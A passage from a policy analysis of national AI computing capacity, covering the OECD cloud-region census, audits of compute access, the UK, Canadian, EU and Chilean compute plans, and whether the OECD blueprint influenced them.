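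The estimate that American law could reach about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity is much weaker. Richardson and colleagues took a figure of 54 per cent for capacity inside the United States, from the market researcher Synergy, and added 48 per cent of the remainder (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76). Synergy's figure comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that big cloud and internet companies run. The 48 per cent is a share of money in a mixed sample that includes unbuilt projects.

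### Owning at home or renting abroad

The main argument for domestic ownership is that a foreign government could demand data from the company that runs the computing for a country's hospitals or tax system, or a foreign supplier could withdraw its service in a dispute. The OECD accepts that security priorities could justify attention to domestically owned compute. Cloud companies have responded with products they call sovereign. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines those from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and finds that they can increase domestic control but often shift a country's dependence rather than reduce it.

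Supporters of renting reply that a country can lose more by going without good systems than by depending on foreign ones. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, argues that no state can dominate every layer of AI, and that failing to use the best systems is a serious risk. Brookings recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries buy from several suppliers and make it easy to move work between them. Building at home also carries risks. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or similar trouble in 12 per cent of the projects they studied, often because of regulation, politics or a lack of money, energy, skilled people or chips. The share was 27 per cent in Ireland and 25 per cent in both France and the Netherlands.

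Renting can be much cleaner too. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, modelled a cluster of 1,024 GPUs running at full power all year. It would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide in Bangladesh, which burns a lot of fossil fuel for electricity, and 412 tonnes in Sweden. In the United Arab Emirates, it could use 34.3 million litres of water a year with evaporative cooling, or about 0.6 million if the machines were cooled in a bath of liquid. These estimates use national averages, so a particular site could do much better or worse.

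The environmental case for renting depends heavily on the country. The same cluster would emit 1,964 tonnes in Kenya, close to the 1,647 tonnes it would emit on hydropower in Oregon. Hosting machines domestically instead of renting would therefore add little carbon for Kenya but a lot for Bangladesh.

Ownership also protects against some risks better than others. A foreign court will find it much harder to obtain medical records if a domestic operator holds them on domestic soil. If chip exports stop, a country that owns its machines can keep using them for a while, but it will eventually need replacements from the same few suppliers. The strongest case is therefore for owning enough compute to handle work that a country can't risk exposing or interrupting, and renting much of the rest. To work out how much that is, a government would need to know which of its essential services already run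 on rented machines.

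## Whether countries have gained data and plans since 2023

Since 2023, researchers have published much better comparisons of countries' computing power, and several governments have funded computers for AI, but almost nobody has published a national total of computing power.

### Counting cloud regions

In October 2025, the OECD published its main attempt to fill the gap, a working paper by Lehdonvirta and colleagues on public cloud compute. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* presents the paper as a way to put the blueprint's ideas about data collection into practice.

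A cloud region is a geographic area in which a cloud company runs one or more data centres. Customers who rent a GPU have to choose its region, so companies must tell the public where each type of chip is available. The method uses this in four steps:

1. Choose the providers. The full method covers nine, which together receive over 70 per cent of world spending on public cloud.
2. List every region that each provider offers, using its website and customer interface, and assign each region to a country.
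3. Record which types of AI chip customers can rent in each region.
4. Sort countries by the best chip on offer: one that can train advanced models, one that is mainly useful for running finished models, or none.

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins report an October 2023 pilot census of six cloud providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They treated NVIDIA's A100 (2020) and H100 (2023) chips as suitable for training, and the older V100 (2017) as more suitable for inference. The census found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, with 101 of them in OECD countries.

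| Best chip on offer in October 2023 | Economies | OECD members among them |
|---|---|---|
| A100 or H100, suitable for training | 17 | 13 |
| V100, mainly for inference | 13 | 4 |
| Cloud regions, but none of these chips | 9 | 5 |
| No region from the six providers | All others | 16 |

More than half of the OECD's 38 members therefore hosted none of these chips in the six companies' clouds. China had 27 regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, but counting regions is as misleading as counting supercomputers. The United States had 18 regions with A100s and eight with H100s, while China had nine with A100s and none with H100s. The only other region with H100s was in the Netherlands.

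### Which chips, but not how many

The census counts a region with 50 A100s the same as a region with 50,000. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from the big cloud companies, but none could or would give numbers, which the companies treat as highly confidential. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. If they're right, the gap between countries is wider than the census shows, though their view is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

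The census also leaves out machines that governments or private companies run for themselves. Finland had one cloud region, with no GPUs, so it falls into the same group as countries with almost no AI hardware. Yet the Finnish town of Kajaani hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs.

In 2021 the OECD's task force planned to count government computers first. The OECD started with public clouds instead, partly because, it says, there is often no public data on government facilities. Finding out which chips Amazon rents out in a member country was easier than finding out what that country's own government runs. This supports the 2023 blueprint's complaint about data better than the blueprint's survey did, because the OECD discovered the problem by trying to collect the figures.

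The version now on OECD.AI, the organisation's AI policy site, works on a finer scale. As the OECD describes it, software queries each provider about its availability zones, which are subdivisions of a region. It covers seven providers, and the OECD plans to add others, including Huawei, Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave. Each chip falls into one of four tiers:

| Tier | Train a model | Fine-tune a model (adjust it with extra data) | Run a model |
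|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |

The OECD assigns each zone the tier of its best chip. The top tier is broad, including both the A100 and NVIDIA's much newer B300. The OECD also lists one Google chip, the TPU v3, in both of the top two tiers. The national shares can also mislead, because a country whose only zone offers one tier 1 chip scores 100 per cent, while a country with 30 of its 60 zones in tier 1 scores 50 per cent.

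These figures can't show how much a country has gained since the pilot, because the unit, the list of providers and the classification have all changed. For instance, the V100 has moved from the inference group to tier 2. The OECD advises caution when comparing versions.

It hopes to add data on energy use and data centre capacity. These would help estimate the quantity of computing power, because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 14-megawatt site could run at most 10,000. A statistician would still have to find out how much of the site was doing AI work.

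### Two audits and an index

The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023) did report some quantities. The institute, which advises governments, hired the research company Omdia to audit 55 countries on 25 indicators, from hardware to skills. The audit put the number of installed servers at 29.3 million in the United States and 15.8 million in China. It also found that 47 per cent of the countries had no local access to Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services for machine learning and similar work.

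But those are servers of every kind, because the institute deliberately defined compute more broadly than the OECD had, as the ability to store, process and transfer data at scale. Its audit therefore describes a country's digital infrastructure without separating the part that matters most for AI.

The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* added 12 countries, including Chile and Colombia, for a total of 67. It dropped seven indicators and introduced four, including clean energy and demand for AI skills, leaving 22. The institute still concluded that few leaders had the right information on what compute they had or would need. The institute advises governments, so it has some interest in finding them badly informed, but the report also cites China's refusal to declare new supercomputers to the Top500 list as a concrete example of data getting worse.

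A more recent comparison, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), covers seven countries and the European Union up to August 2026. It lists individual facilities and spending commitments but does not present them as national totals, because public sources rarely give a full inventory of private clusters or show how heavily companies use them.

In February 2026, the OECD (2026) also published the OECD.AI Index, which combines many indicators to measure national AI capabilities and progress in carrying out the OECD's AI recommendation. Lehdonvirta and colleagues designed their cloud data to feed into it. The index can help a government see how it compares with others, which was the second of Strier's three questions. The missing total can't be calculated from the index, because combining the cloud data with other indicators doesn't show how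 many chips there are.

### More strategies and more machines

The number of countries with an AI strategy has kept growing, reaching 95 by Faveri and Bhasin's count. More than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Stanford HAI warns that its data cover what governments published, not whether they carried it out.

Supercomputers are better evidence of action than plans are. Stanford HAI counts large AI supercomputers that are public or partly public, using data from the research group Epoch AI. By 2025 China had 85, Europe and Central Asia 44 (up from three in 2018), North America 41, and the rest of East Asia and the Pacific 27. Latin America and the Caribbean had eight, the Middle East and North Africa three, and South Asia two. The count doesn't account for the machines' size, and private clusters still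 hold most of the world's large-scale capacity.

### Four plans and three tests

The table uses three tests to assess whether Britain, Canada, the European Union and Chile first worked out how much computing power they had and how much they needed. It is based on what they had published by the end of 2025. Chile is one of the smaller countries in the blueprint.

| | Stocktake of capacity | Estimate of need | Dated and funded plan |
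|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, for public research machines | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Partly | Partly, for research | Yes |
| European Union | Partly, for shared public machines | Targets more than estimates | Yes for AI factories, partly for gigafactories |
| Chile | Partly, for data centres | No | Partly |

Britain comes closest to passing all three. Its Future of Compute review, begun in 2022, reported in March 2023, days after the OECD published the blueprint. The review assessed the machines available to researchers and recommended an exascale computer and at least 3,000 top-grade AI chips. Progress after that was uneven. The Tony Blair Institute found that in 2023 Meta bought 30 times as many H100 AI chips as the British government bought for its new AI Research Resource, a set of public machines for AI. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of planned spending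 on computing, and that November the institute listed Britain among the countries that had slowed down.

The government's Compute Roadmap of July 2025 restored much of the ambition. Public AI capacity had risen from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 1,000 petaflops), and the government aimed for 420 by 2030. It also estimated that the country would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centre capacity by then. The public machines would meet only a small part of that. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) lists academics, scientists and selected industry partners as the main users of Britain's public compute, so a hospital or an ordinary company would mostly have to rent computing power elsewhere.

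The figure of 21 exaFLOPS can also mislead. Nearly all of it comes from Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 NVIDIA chips. Japan's ABCI 3.0, the latest version of the AI cloud mentioned in the blueprint, has 6,128 chips of the same generation, but Prabhakar and colleagues give its peak as 6.22 exaFLOPS. The Japanese figure is for calculations with 16-bit numbers, while the British one appears to be for 8-bit numbers with a shortcut that skips zeros. Each of these differences doubles the theoretical speed. Measured the same way as ABCI 3.0, Isambard-AI would reach a little over 5 exaFLOPS. A government that compared the two figures would think Britain's machine was more than three times as fast, when it is probably somewhat slower. The lack of a standard unit, which the OECD pointed out in 2023, can still cause errors this large.

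Canada did best on funding. In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute wrote that the Canadian government had not publicly disclosed a dedicated investment vehicle for AI infrastructure. In December 2024 Canada launched its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, with up to 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years: 700 million to encourage private data centres, 1 billion for public supercomputers and 300 million to help smaller companies pay for compute. Canada's earlier assessment of need covered research infrastructure in general, so it can't show whether 2 billion dollars is the right amount for AI.

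By October 2025, the European Union had selected 19 "AI factories", centres that combine supercomputers with support for start-ups and researchers. It also proposed up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a fund of 20 billion euros to help attract private investors. The gigafactories were still proposals at the end of 2025. The number of chips is a target for competing with the largest companies rather than an estimate of what European users need.

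The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues that the EU has focused almost entirely on training and neglected inference. A developer can train a model on a public machine such as LUMI, but then has to rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to serve its users. The estimate of need therefore omits inference, which usually accounts for most of a system's computing.

Chile had two cloud regions in the 2023 census, one of them with V100 chips. Its National Data Centres Plan of December 2024 deals mainly with where private companies can build and how they get permits and electricity. The plan may well bring more machines into the country, but it doesn't establish how many AI chips Chilean researchers, companies and public services need, or guarantee them access to the ones that arrive.

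All four governments found it easier to promise facilities than to estimate need. Estimating need for 2030 is hard because it depends on guessing how many people will use AI and how much computing each use will take, and both are changing fast. But the British example shows that a government can publish a rough figure and revise it later.

### Did the blueprint cause any of this?

The blueprint clearly influenced measurement. The Tony Blair Institute cites it and says its own framework expands on it, and the cloud census grew directly out of it. The World Bank uses the institute's definition of compute in a report on AI. But even here the OECD wasn't the only cause. At the start of December 2022, almost three months before the blueprint came out, the British technology trade association techUK (2022) reported that the institute was already creating a National Compute Index.

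The blueprint's influence on national plans is much harder to find. Britain had started its review before the blueprint came out, and British officials co-chaired the Expert Group, so Britain could have influenced the OECD as easily as the reverse. Stanford HAI attributes Europe's growth largely to coordinated programmes such as the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which dates from 2018. If Canada or Chile cited the blueprint, that would show only that their officials had read it.

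A much bigger event, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, came about three weeks before the OECD's committee approved the blueprint. Companies then competed for AI chips on an enormous scale. The Tony Blair Institute reports that Microsoft ordered 462,000 H100s and H800s in 2024, three times its purchases of the year before. Governments could see that compute had become scarce and valuable without reading the OECD's paper.

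The order in which governments acted helps to separate the two explanations. The OECD had advised them to take stock, estimate their needs and then plan. If they had mainly been following that advice, inventories and estimates should have come first and been the most common. If they had mainly been rushing to get chips, they would have funded and bought machines first and taken inventories later or never. Canada and the EU fit the second pattern much better, and Britain, which did take stock first, had begun before the blueprint. So the blueprint probably gave officials useful vocabulary and arguments, while demand for AI was the main reason governments spent the money.

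Governments have another motive for more recent spending. In June 2026, the US government required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, and the company withdrew them worldwide until 1 July. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that this demonstrated a risk of depending on foreign AI that had been theoretical. They also think that almost no country can train models at the leaders' pace, and that running models on domestic machines is more realistic. The US order came too late to explain the plans of 2024 and 2025, but it gives governments a reason to keep funding them.

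### Too much attention to compute?

By 2026 some critics were making the opposite complaint to the blueprint's. Kerry and Mishra (2026), in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, argue that many governments are trying to copy a generic "stack" of compute, chips, models and rules. They want countries to start from industries where they are already strong, and to build the data, institutions, talent and local expertise that make AI useful there. Bangladesh, for example, could use computer vision to check the quality of garments, and Norway could use robots and sensors to make offshore energy production safer. The second author, Saurabh Mishra, is very probably the economist of the same name who helped count the 269 words on compute in the average strategy in 2021.

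Kerry and Mishra's evidence is stronger on specialisation than on what the plans contain. They used a database of private companies that raised more than $1.5 million between 2014 and 2025, which shows that countries attract AI investment in different industries. They did not repeat the 2021 word count or measure how much of each government's budget goes to hardware. Their main American example, the Trump administration's AI plan, emphasises skills and research as well as national capacity, so it illustrates a lack of attention to particular industries more than an overemphasis on compute.

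The warning about hardware is still sound, and other sources offer better evidence for it. The Tony Blair Institute found that countries in sub-Saharan Africa have an average of 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. If a government in sub-Saharan Africa spent its whole budget on GPUs, they could sit idle because the electricity supply is unreliable.

The OECD made a similar point in 2023, when it put people, policy and access alongside capacity in its advice. The new complaint is consistent with the old one, because governments can spend too much on compute when they haven't worked out how much they need. If Bangladesh's garment factories could check cloth with small models on ordinary cameras and computers, a national training cluster would do little for them, and an honest estimate of need would show this before the government bought one.
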